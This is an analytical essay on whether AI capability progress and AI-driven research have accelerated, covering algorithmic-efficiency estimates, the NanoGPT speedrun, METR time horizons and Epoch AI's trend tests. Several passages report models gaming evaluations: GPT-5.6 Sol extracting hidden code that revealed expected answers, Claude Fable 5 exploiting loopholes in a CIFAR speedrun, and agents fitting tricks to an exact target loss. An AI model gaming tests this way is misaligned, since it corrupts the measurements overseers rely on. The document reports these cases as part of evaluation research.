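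The combined gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44×, which is too high because the gains overlap. Gundlach's team had found the same kind of overlap, and it could become a serious problem as AI takes over more experiments. If AI agents found a hundred small improvements where people used to find ten, a company that multiplied all the gains together would report a huge acceleration, even if a model combining them was barely better than before.

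Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most. A small model has little capacity to spare for low-quality data, whereas a large one may do better with a bigger and messier dataset. Forethought cites a paper which found that, with enough compute, not filtering at all works best. If filtering does help small models most, tests on them would overstate how much new filters improve frontier models, and a burst of work on filtering would look like a larger acceleration than it was.

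Leading companies also spend billions of dollars a year on data, including simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. A sharp rise in that spending could make models improve faster without any automation of research. But Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could make this kind of progress themselves, by training models on different data and seeing what works. A data-driven acceleration could therefore come from higher spending or from automated research, and the only way to tell which would be to have records of who or what did the work.

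Distillation, which trains a small model to match a larger one, can make efficiency gains look bigger than they are. Suppose a company uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train a large model and then 10²⁴ FLOP to distill it into an equally capable small one. A dataset that lists only the small model's own compute will show a 10× gain in efficiency, even though the company needed 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total to produce the small model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from, for about 3% of the compute.

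A rise in distillation would therefore speed up measured catch-up progress, but Anson Ho notes in his guide to software progress for Epoch AI that it wouldn't by itself improve the best models. Researchers can exclude distilled models from their data only if developers disclose them. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

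Developers seldom publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. Leaving it out made little difference when the amount was tiny. But suppose a company uses 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training in each of two years and raises its reinforcement learning compute from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly doubling its total. An outsider who counts only pre-training will see no increase in compute and will credit the whole improvement to better algorithms. This error is largest when reinforcement learning compute grows fastest, so it tends to make algorithmic progress appear to speed up when it hasn't.

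The first reasoning models also brought a large one-off gain, equivalent to a roughly 10× increase in training compute on science and mathematics benchmarks, according to Ho's guide. Such a jump could be mistaken for a lasting change in the rate of progress.

Reasoning models also perform better with more compute per task. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect in *More compute, more capability* (2026) by giving models different token budgets. On its cybersecurity tasks, one recent model's time horizon at 80% success rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about four hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the frontier trend among models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

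A small fixed token budget can hide part of an acceleration. The longest tasks need the most tokens, so the budget cuts them off first, and the newest models are the most likely to complete them. But if evaluators keep raising the budget as models improve, they will credit better training with gains that came from spending more per task. METR (2026) argues in a note on metrics that a score at one fixed level of spending isn't good enough when more spending keeps raising the score.

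A flat curve may not show a real limit, either. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that performance can appear to level off because the test limits the number of turns or the time allowed. AISI did find that every model stopped improving within its usual budget on one medical benchmark, HealthBench. Extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, as in coding.

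Around the end of 2025, models may have become better at using long reasoning budgets, a change James Tillman of Forethought describes in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (November 2026). The earliest reasoning models stopped improving once they had reasoned for about as long as they ever did in training, but some newer ones seem to keep improving far beyond that.

Tillman's clearest evidence comes from an experiment on competition mathematics. Researchers trained one model to reason in an unbroken stretch of up to 24,000 tokens, and its performance levelled off at about that length. They trained another to reason in chunks, deleting most of its earlier reasoning each time, and it was still improving at 128,000 tokens. The evidence for the leading companies' models is circumstantial because the companies don't publish how much compute they use per task in training. If Tillman is right, the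 most impressive results could have started to improve faster at about the time people were looking for signs of AI speeding up research, even if automation played no part.

### Benchmarks and missing compute figures

The capability level researchers track can change the measured rate of progress by an order of magnitude. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, but for 88% it halved every 0.67 months. Someone who used an easy threshold for the earlier period and a hard one for the later would mistake the change of threshold for a large acceleration.

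Companies also put more effort into some skills than others. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared each model's scores with the scores its overall capability would predict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. If a company shifts its effort towards coding, and coding tests count heavily in the index, its line on the chart will bend upwards even if its models improve no faster in general. Ho discounts the measured pace only slightly for tuning to benchmarks, because some of the gains carry over to other tasks.

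Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may also have moved to more favourable ways of evaluating their models over the years, which would make later models look better than they are.

Missing compute figures can bias a result in either direction. MIRI's catch-up study used Grok 3, which took a lot of compute, as the starting point for its capability level only because there was no good compute estimate for o1. OpenAI's o1 had reached that level earlier, plausibly with less compute, so starting from Grok 3 made the later fall in compute look steeper. The study's main critic, however, expected that missing data would usually make progress look slower than it was.

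*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a selection problem that would remain even with complete records. Developers decide how much compute to use partly according to how good their methods are, and outsiders can't fully observe that quality. If the companies with the best methods also train the largest models, compute will look more powerful than it is. Because algorithmic progress is expressed as an equivalent amount of compute, the estimate of progress will then be too low. If companies with poor methods use extra compute to make up for them, the estimate will be too high. A change from one pattern to the other, for example because a wealthy newcomer enters the field, would look like a change in the pace of research.

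### Is algorithmic progress fast after all?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks much of the talk about exponential algorithmic progress is confused. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* separates five kinds of improvement that people tend to lump together.

| Kind of improvement | Examples | Byrnes's view of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Network design, optimisers, mixture-of-experts | Probably under 10× since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself |
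| Longer inputs | Forms of attention that need less memory | Very important, but hard to quantify |
| Engineering for particular hardware | Faster code, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 3× to 20× on a fixed set-up, depending on the starting point, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written and synthetic data, distillation | Important, but of unknown size for training efficiency |
| New kinds of ability | Training on human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | Not really a matter of efficiency |

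A gain of 10× since 2018 is only about 30% a year, so Byrnes explains each of the three similar figures of roughly 3–4× a year differently. He attributes the historical 2.8× mostly to bigger training runs getting more out of the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. He accepts that the cost of running a model is falling 3× a year, but attributes this mainly to distillation. He thinks Dario Amodei's 4× probably counts some gains twice.

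Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their theoretical speed. The company buys more chips, and communication problems in the larger cluster lower the figure to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%. They might record a 1.5× compute multiplier, but they have only made the new chips as useful as the old ones, and the company already counts the new chips as extra compute. A company that expands its clusters faster will record more of these repairs, so the double-counting can also produce a false inflection.

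As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes suggests that 6× of this came from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from data. Excluding hardware leaves a 100× improvement, or about 1.9× a year. The breakdown is a guess made to fit the total, so it shows only that the argument could be right. Byrnes also acknowledges having no experience training language models.

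Ho shares some of these doubts but still thinks progress is fast, with a best guess of 10× a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and at 10× a year the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. Ho finds it hard to believe that design changes alone could produce that gain. Data and scale dependence could explain much of the rest, but he isn't convinced that they explain all of it. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress. Scale dependence also can't easily explain why models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little.

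He bases his positive case on the agreement between methods, company statements, and direct comparisons such as gpt-oss-20b against GPT-3. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the methods use the same kinds of public data and share the same flaws. The direct comparisons are more persuasive because they don't depend on a long trend line.

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Byrnes's figure of under 10× since 2018 leaves out data and reasoning, while Ho's figure of 10× a year includes both. A company could make slow progress in network design and rapid progress in everything else. The broader figure is the relevant one for the inflection claim, because AI systems can help with data and reinforcement learning as well as network design, but it is also the most sensitive to changes in spending.

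### What a usable measurement must report

A company could avoid most of these problems by retraining its old recipes. Suppose it says its methods improved 8× in 2026, up from 2.8× in 2025. It should take the recipes from the end of 2024, 2025 and 2026, train each at several model sizes, and report each year's gain at every size. If the 2025 gain is also 8× at the largest size, research didn't speed up, and the apparent speedup came from training larger models. If the 2026 gain is larger than the 2025 gain at every size, the claim that research sped up is much stronger.

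The company would have to measure each recipe as a whole instead of multiplying its parts. The compute total should include reinforcement learning, failed attempts that fed into the final model, and a fair share of the compute used for any larger model that supplied training data. Running each recipe on both the old and the new data would show how much of the gain came from data. The company would also have to report what that data cost.

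Each model needs a curve of scores against spending per task, on the same tests and with the same tools, extended until the scores level off or the money runs out. Where the curve follows a power law, METR suggests reporting its elasticity, roughly the percentage gain in performance from spending 1% more. At least some of the tests should be ones nobody used while developing any of the recipes.

Outsiders can retrain open models, as Patel and Han did, but only at small sizes. The companies have the old recipes and the chips to retrain at full scale, but doing so would take compute away from the next model. In practice they would have to use smaller runs and extrapolate, so they should publish the range of sizes they tested and how much the estimate changes when the fitted exponents change.

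## Timing training and evaluation directly

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers compare successive training recipes by timing how long each takes to train a very small model. Because the runs are timed, outsiders don't have to guess how much compute a secretive developer used. The contest is the most direct public measure of training speed, and METR has used it to compare what AI agents and people achieve per dollar.

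### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the contest hosted in Keller Jordan's code repository, *Modded-NanoGPT*, contestants must train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips, as fast as possible, until its loss falls to 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The model has about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019. The chips, data and target are fixed, but contestants may change the network's design, the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters), the training schedule and the low-level code.

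Machines differ slightly in speed, so contestants first reproduce the current record on their own machines. In METR's example, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the contestant's machine took 86.74 seconds to reproduce it. With the new changes, the same machine took 86.22 seconds. Subtracting this 0.52-second improvement from the old record gave a new official record of 85.58 seconds.

| Date | Record time | Speedup since May 2024 |
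|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | 1× |
| January 2025 | about 3 min | 15× |
| July 2025 | about 3 min | 15× |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 min 20 s | 19× |
| March 2026 | 1 min 26 s | 31× |
| June 2026 | 1 min 17 s | 35× |

Most of the early drop came from applying existing research. METR (2026) traced the ideas behind the 77 records set by March 2026. Ideas taken straight from existing papers or libraries cut the time by 6.7×, adaptations of existing work by a further 3.0×, and ideas invented in the contest by 1.6×. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, an optimiser called Muon, compared with a third of the later ones. The 15-fold gain in the first eight months therefore reflects years of earlier research and doesn't measure how fast the field was moving in 2024. From January 2025 to June 2026 the time fell 2.3×, a little under 2× a year.

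That later stretch appears to contain a bend, since the record hardly moved for the first half of 2025 and then fell steadily. METR thinks it conceivable that contestants were using AI without crediting it. The change could also reflect how much free time a few volunteers had, since two people set 25 of the first 82 records, and one of them took part for only three or four months.

By March 2026, four records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate in depth, though recent human records looked similar. One agent found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. The four successes are hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed, what the attempts cost, or how closely people directed them.

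### Fewer operations, or faster ones

The speedrun counts seconds, whereas algorithmic progress is a fall in the number of operations. The two are related as follows:

training time = operations ÷ (peak speed of the chips × share of that speed in use)

Suppose a run needs 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, and its chips can together perform 8 × 10¹⁵ per second. At 40% of that peak speed, the run takes 150 seconds. If an engineer rewrites the code so that the chips spend less time waiting for data and reach 50% of peak, the same operations take 120 seconds. Storing numbers less precisely can also shorten the run, because chips process them faster.

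Contestants use both routes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a record holder's 2025 account, lists a lower-precision final layer and a faster way of sharing updates between chips, alongside changes to how the model learns. But Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimated the number of operations behind each record and found that it fell almost as fast as training time. Everything else contributed only about a 1.1× speedup over the whole contest.

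Gundlach also had Claude assign each record to one main type of innovation. Changes to the network's architecture, such as new activation functions and skip connections, contributed the most, ahead of optimisers and systems work. Many records combine several changes, so the choice of main type is partly a matter of judgement.

The engineering gains look small partly because the starting code from 2024 was already very efficient. To estimate the earlier gains, Gundlach compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019, about $43,000–50,000, with the $672 that the researcher Andrej Karpathy spent repeating it in 2024. Hardware had become about 10 times cheaper, and Karpathy's version used about a third of the operations. That leaves a factor of roughly 2.25 for using the chips more efficiently. The inputs could be off by a factor of four, so the true gain might be negligible or fairly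 large.

Parker Whitfill estimates a total speedup of 707× on fixed hardware, much higher than Gundlach's estimate of about 75× for the total cost reduction. METR reports that the two agree that operations have fallen by about 1.6–1.7× a year since 2019, so most of the gap must come from their different estimates of the gain from faster execution.

A rate of 1.6× a year is well below the historical estimate of 2.8×, but the contest holds the data fixed. Adding a rough allowance for better data and better use of it brings Gundlach's figure to about 2.2×.

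### What an agent's money buys

In July 2026 METR used the speedrun to introduce the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. With less money the agent would achieve more, and with more money the person would. The measure assumes that agents find the easy gains cheaply but run out of improvements sooner than people do. If agents stayed ahead at every budget, there would be no horizon.

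To draw the human curve, METR asked two prolific contestants how long their records had taken. They recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together cut the time by 9.8%, or some 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, and scaled up its estimates because they were too low for those six. From both sources, METR estimated about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

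This price seems to have stayed roughly constant as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which surprised METR. The price leaves out the work of researchers whose papers inspired the contestants, and much of the time contestants spent thinking and discussing ideas.

METR then had six models try to improve on the record from March 2026. Each model had 32 H100 chips, up to five days and a budget of up to $10,000. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5's was $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8's was the highest at $3,300.

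At $3,300, a person would be expected to find an improvement of about 1.3%, and Opus 4.8 had found about the same. At $10,000, the person would be expected to reach 4%, while Opus 4.8 finished at around 1.5%. METR concluded that agents working alone had so far had minimal effect on progress in the contest. It didn't test people working with agents, which is how most researchers use them.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best models' ideas, but only 50–60% of their measured speedup. Some of the remaining speedup came from tricks fitted to the exact target loss, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of it. The maintainer described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but called GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data-loading code "the coolest one".

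The horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon drops from $3,300 to $120, below GPT-5.5's $160. If it costs $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400. The speedup itself is more certain than the dollar figure. METR also had to discard runs that started from a November 2024 record, because the models had memorized later improvements. One model wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements".

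Newer models have done better in experiments by Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for automated research. The experiments used a track of the contest in which only the optimiser and related settings may change, and entries are scored by training steps rather than seconds. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that made about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 chip-hours. They reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. The agents relied on ideas that people were publishing during the experiment, and staff intervened about 100 times. Neither agent could improve on the baseline when told to come up with original ideas.

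Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger experiment that followed in August, with 153 runs by 18 models and no internet access. Agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human claim was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in under nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. The models mostly found the same ideas, but the best ones handled noisy results more carefully and retested old failures.

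That is a large improvement over the models METR had tested. However, no run produced a fundamentally new method, and catching up with a record is easier than setting one. Prime Intellect didn't estimate what the same progress would have cost in human labour, so the result can't be converted into an expenditure horizon.

AI has also lowered the main record. Wang (2026) reported in June that an automated system built by Recursive had cut it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. That 3% reduction is equivalent to about $7,400 of human work at METR's rate.

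### Looking for a bend in other fields

In August 2026 METR compared rates of public discovery in software security, mathematics and algorithms, looking for a change of slope around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

Security showed the sharpest change. The table gives the number of reported vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker might exploit.

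| Software | All of 2025 | 2026, up to the date shown |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) |

AI received credit for 42% of the cURL discoveries but only 1.3% of Microsoft's, so either many finders don't mention AI or something else also contributed to the increase. The more serious categories generally grew less. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used rose only slightly, though exploitation can come months or years after a flaw is disclosed.

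Mathematics had probably sped up too, but METR found this harder to measure. Combinatorics submissions to the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled between January and July 2026, which shows only that people were writing more papers. AI had helped settle three problems from well-known lists, which METR called weak evidence of acceleration.

METR found no appreciable acceleration in algorithms. It tracked seven series: the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar image-recognition contest called CIFAR-10, text compression, two measures of progress in mixed-integer programming (a kind of planning problem), the chess engine Stockfish, and the theoretical cost of multiplying large matrices. Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of change. Only the two training contests included records set with AI, and the gains from those records weren't unusually large.

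Some of the seven could hardly have shown a bend by August. The compression record hadn't changed since October 2023, and one of the programming series gets a new data point only once a year. The two training contests are better tests, but their results can still be hard to attribute. Claude Fable 5 produced a 1.828-second run on CIFAR-10 that the organisers hadn't acknowledged. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a model that beat the record and exploited loopholes in the task.

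METR offers four explanations for the difference between fields. People may have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities, and Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them. Models may be better at some kinds of discovery than others. Companies may keep their algorithmic discoveries secret. Records in some fields may be too poor to show a change that did happen.

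Secrecy is the explanation that matters most for the inflection claim, and there is some evidence for that explanation. Google said that its AlphaEvolve system sped up one piece of Gemini's training code by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%, and companies presumably don't announce every such gain. Anthropic also restricted how much the public version of Fable 5 helps build frontier models, so outsiders may be competing with weaker tools than the company's own staff use. But secrecy is a poor explanation for the Stockfish result, because Stockfish's developers work in the open. That result could instead be due to low spending, or to the engine having already been optimised for over a decade.

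### From small models to the frontier

Some speedrun ideas carry over to much larger models. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, were trained with the Muon optimizer. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many of the improvements in nanochat, the cheap replication of GPT-2, came from the speedrun. Gundlach applied the speedrun's methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found gains similar to, but slightly smaller than, those at the original size.

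Other ideas probably won't carry over. Jordan says so about some of them, and a learning-rate adjustment that suits one small network may be useless in another. The contest also can't measure gains that grow with compute, which Gundlach's team found made up most of the historical progress. It leaves out new data, reinforcement learning and nearly everything else that happens after pre-training.

Speedrun experiments also cost much less than those at a frontier company. The two contestants whom METR interviewed had each spent only about $3,000–4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." At a frontier company, confirming that an idea about pre-training works may take millions of dollars of compute. A sudden acceleration in the speedrun would be good evidence that AI can improve training methods when experiments are cheap, but much weaker evidence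 about the pace inside a company. The lack of an acceleration is likewise only weak evidence that AI isn't speeding up progress there.

### Why testing has become harder

A faster training run speeds up development only if testing is fast enough to keep up. Even in the speedrun, where training takes less than 90 seconds, checking an improvement takes longer than training the model, because chance differences between runs can be as large as the gains contestants now look for. METR therefore ran each promising solution at least 40 times, which takes nearly an hour on one machine.

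For large models, software can mark many tests automatically. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model attempts each task in METR's suite six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. These could in theory finish in about a day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repairs, and people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. Language models help flag these runs, but people make the final decision.

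Tests also become too easy as models improve. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%, so the suite must include enough long tasks that the model fails. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated.

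In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and could say only that its time horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR published the result in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The top of the interval is 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings. If time horizons double every four months, that is nearly 11 months of progress, so METR could not use the test to distinguish an ordinary new model from one that was most of a year ahead of the trend. The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.6, for which *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

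Longer tasks would help, but somebody has to write them and time skilled people doing them. One attempt at a 16-hour task takes a person two working days. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* says that even an incomplete set of human timings for the older tasks took several researcher-years. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that models may master a new benchmark before its designers finish it.

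Cheating has also made the scores less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the tests, in one case extracting hidden code that gave away the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

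Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations, which might have eased the shortage, but METR's staff found none of the results useful.

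## Testing whether the trend has bent

Even with reliable scores, an analyst can easily see a bend that isn't there. The analyst should choose which series to test before looking at the results, because among dozens of benchmarks, progress on a few will have sped up by chance. The analyst should then fit several trend lines to the older scores, some straight and some bending upwards, and check how well each predicts the newer scores. Finally, the analyst should repeat the test with different start dates and sets of models, in case the result depends on one arbitrary choice.

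The newer scores matter because a curve that can bend will fit past scores at least as well as a straight line, whether or not the trend has changed. Suppose a company's best models score 100, 105, 110, 115 and 125 at half-yearly intervals. A straight line fitted to these scores predicts 129 for the next model, and a quadratic curve predicts 134. If the next model scores 135, the line misses by 6 and the curve by 1. But if the 125 was a fluke and the next model also scores 125, which matches the old trend of 5 points every half-year, the line misses by 4 and the curve by 9.

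### Epoch AI's test of four series

The fullest public test of this kind is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which came out in April. It covers four series.

| Series | What the models do | Evidence of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Many different benchmarks | Strong |
| METR time horizon at 50% success | Software and research tasks | Strong |
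| Mathematics index | Problems from school competitions up to research level | Strong |
| WeirdML V2 index | Machine-learning problems, with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools | None |

Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon, so that steady doubling would make a straight line, and fitted eight curves to each series. The candidates were a single straight line, a line that could bend at one date, a pair of lines (one for reasoning models and one for all other models), and five smooth curves that steepen at different speeds. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

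For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its prediction errors on later models. They then added the next model to the fit, measured the errors again, and repeated this through the rest of the data. They tested forecasts ranging from the next model alone to a full year ahead, but had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the following six months.

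The pair of lines gave the best forecasts overall on the three series that sped up. Reasoning models started at a higher level than the others and then improved two to three times as fast. Several of the smooth curves did nearly as well, so the data don't show whether progress moved to a new steady rate or is still speeding up. The researchers judged which curves were close to the best by dropping one model at a time and checking whether the ranking changed. They call this an approximate technique, not a formal test.

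They also varied which models they included. One version used only models that set a new record on release, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A company that releases models more often can seem to be improving faster, so another version drew straight lines between records and gave every day equal weight. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

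The result is fairly convincing, but agreement across three of the four series is weaker evidence than it appears because the ECI and the mathematics index share some benchmarks. The winning curve also benefited from hindsight. Few analysts in mid-2024 would have thought to fit a separate line to reasoning models, but by April 2026 everyone knew how well those models had done. Testing on unseen scores guards against overfitting, but it doesn't prevent people from choosing candidate curves based on what they already know about the outcome.

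Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier test, didn't use the reasoning label. It fitted two connected line segments to the 17 models that had set ECI records between December 2021 and December 2025. Of 5,000 possible dates for the join, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors, with the slope rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The bent line also scored better than a straight one on two standard criteria that penalise extra complexity. When the test was repeated on 2,000 resampled datasets, the bent line won in 90% of them on one criterion and in about 80% on the other.

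The uncertainty is still large. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3× to 3.1×, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. All of those dates fall before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024.

This is probably because connected segments can't represent a jump. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, reasoning models start about 4.7 points above the trend for other models and then gain 14 points a year, compared with 6. Extended backwards, the steeper line meets the shallower one in about February 2024. A fit with connected segments will tend to put the bend near that crossing, months before the jump. April would then be too early to look for the cause.

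### Why the 2024 bend is not evidence of automation

The bend came too early for automation to be a likely cause. Claude still wrote very little of Anthropic's code in 2024, and AI tools could hardly have doubled the pace of research while doing so little of the work.

Other causes fit the timing better. Epoch AI points to three changes that came within a few months of each other and whose effects the test can't separate: models began to write out their reasoning, companies did more reinforcement learning in post-training, and models used more compute on each answer.

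The WeirdML result also points towards training methods. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer automatically, as in mathematics and programming, and the three series that sped up draw heavily on those subjects. WeirdML also involves programming, but companies haven't focused their training on its restrictive set-up. A general speed-up in research would probably have raised scores there too. This evidence is weak because the WeirdML series includes only about a year of models from before the change, so the test could have missed a bend.

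The 2024 bend also affects the baseline for later claims of acceleration, because progress rose from 6 points a year to 14. Anyone who used the older rate as a baseline would find a large acceleration and might attribute it to AI help. Anthropic's policy avoids this mistake by also using the fastest rate without significant AI help as a baseline.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizons show a similar change. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The evidence for this possible speedup came from only six models, according to *METR Time Horizons*. After METR updated its tasks in January 2026, the doubling time was about four months for models from 2024 and 2025 together, and three months for models from 2025 alone.

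Even shortening the doubling time from four months to three raises a year's growth from 8× to 16×, so the choice of start date matters a great deal. The seven-month figure covers 2019 to 2025 and therefore mixes slow years with some fast ones. The three-month figure has less mixing but relies on a single year of models.

The ECI implies roughly the same doubling time for the recent period. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months. But the size of the speed-up depends on the method. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four means 75% more doublings a year, whereas Epoch AI's test with connected segments found a speed-up of only 40% in METR's series, starting in October 2024.

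The answer also depends on the required success rate, so an analyst who saw both the 50% and 80% charts before choosing one could pick the answer they preferred. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons* observed that the 80% series seemed to rise quickly for a while and then return to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. The 50% series didn't show that slowdown. Todd noted that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success but on or slightly below it at 80%.

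The longest tasks have the most influence on the newest models' results, but their timings are the least reliable. METR measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If those estimates are too high, the latest models' time horizons are too, and the recent trend looks too steep. METR also found the trend somewhat sensitive to which tasks it included. By spring 2026 the best models were too capable for the suite to measure well, so it couldn't show whether a second bend had begun.

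### How soon a doubling would show

Ho, Denain and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly they could detect a sudden acceleration with their capability scale. They simulated models whose capability rose steadily, then two, four or eight times as fast, and generated noisy benchmark scores for them. They estimated capability from those scores alone, fitted a line with one bend to the leading models, and counted an acceleration as detected once the slope had increased enough.

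With moderate noise, a doubling was detected within two to three months if every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did, as might happen if one or two companies automated their research first. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

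However, the method often raises false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Suppose a real doubling occurs in 10 out of 100 periods and the method catches all of them. It will also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90 periods, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms will be real. Testing more series makes false alarms more likely. With four unrelated series and no acceleration in any of them, the chance of at least one would be 85%.

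Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to prompt further investigation, alongside other evidence. When they ran it on real scores, they found a bend in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 a year on their scale. That is a factor of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2, so they would have had to reject the 2024 acceleration if they had applied the test strictly.

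The simulations also left out one-time jumps, which are harder to tell apart from a lasting change. Suppose a company's best score is 150 and has been rising 10 points a year. In one case, a new technique adds 5 points at once, and the score then goes back to rising 10 points a year. In the other, the rate doubles to 20 points a year.

| Months since the change | Old trend | Single 5-point jump | Doubled rate |
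|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 155 | 150 |
| 6 | 155 | 160 | 160 |
| 12 | 160 | 165 | 170 |
| 18 | 165 | 170 | 180 |

After six months, both scenarios put the company 5 points above the old trend, so you couldn't tell from a model released that month which had happened. After twelve months, the doubled rate puts the company 10 points above the old trend, while the jump still puts it 5 above.

More generally, the two scenarios meet after a time equal to the size of the jump divided by the increase in the yearly rate. Doubling the current ECI trend would add 14 points a year, so it would match a 5-point jump after about 4.3 months and pull 5 points ahead after another 4.3 months. Even then, a single model might not show which scenario is right. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score in Epoch AI's data runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is wider than the 5-point gap between the scenarios. Several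 models in a row on the steeper path would be much better evidence.

### The case of Claude Mythos

Todd faced this problem in spring 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5 and announced Mythos about two months later. On Anthropic's internal index, Mythos appeared to show six months of progress in two. But outside estimates put it at about 161 on the public ECI, roughly on the industry's trend.

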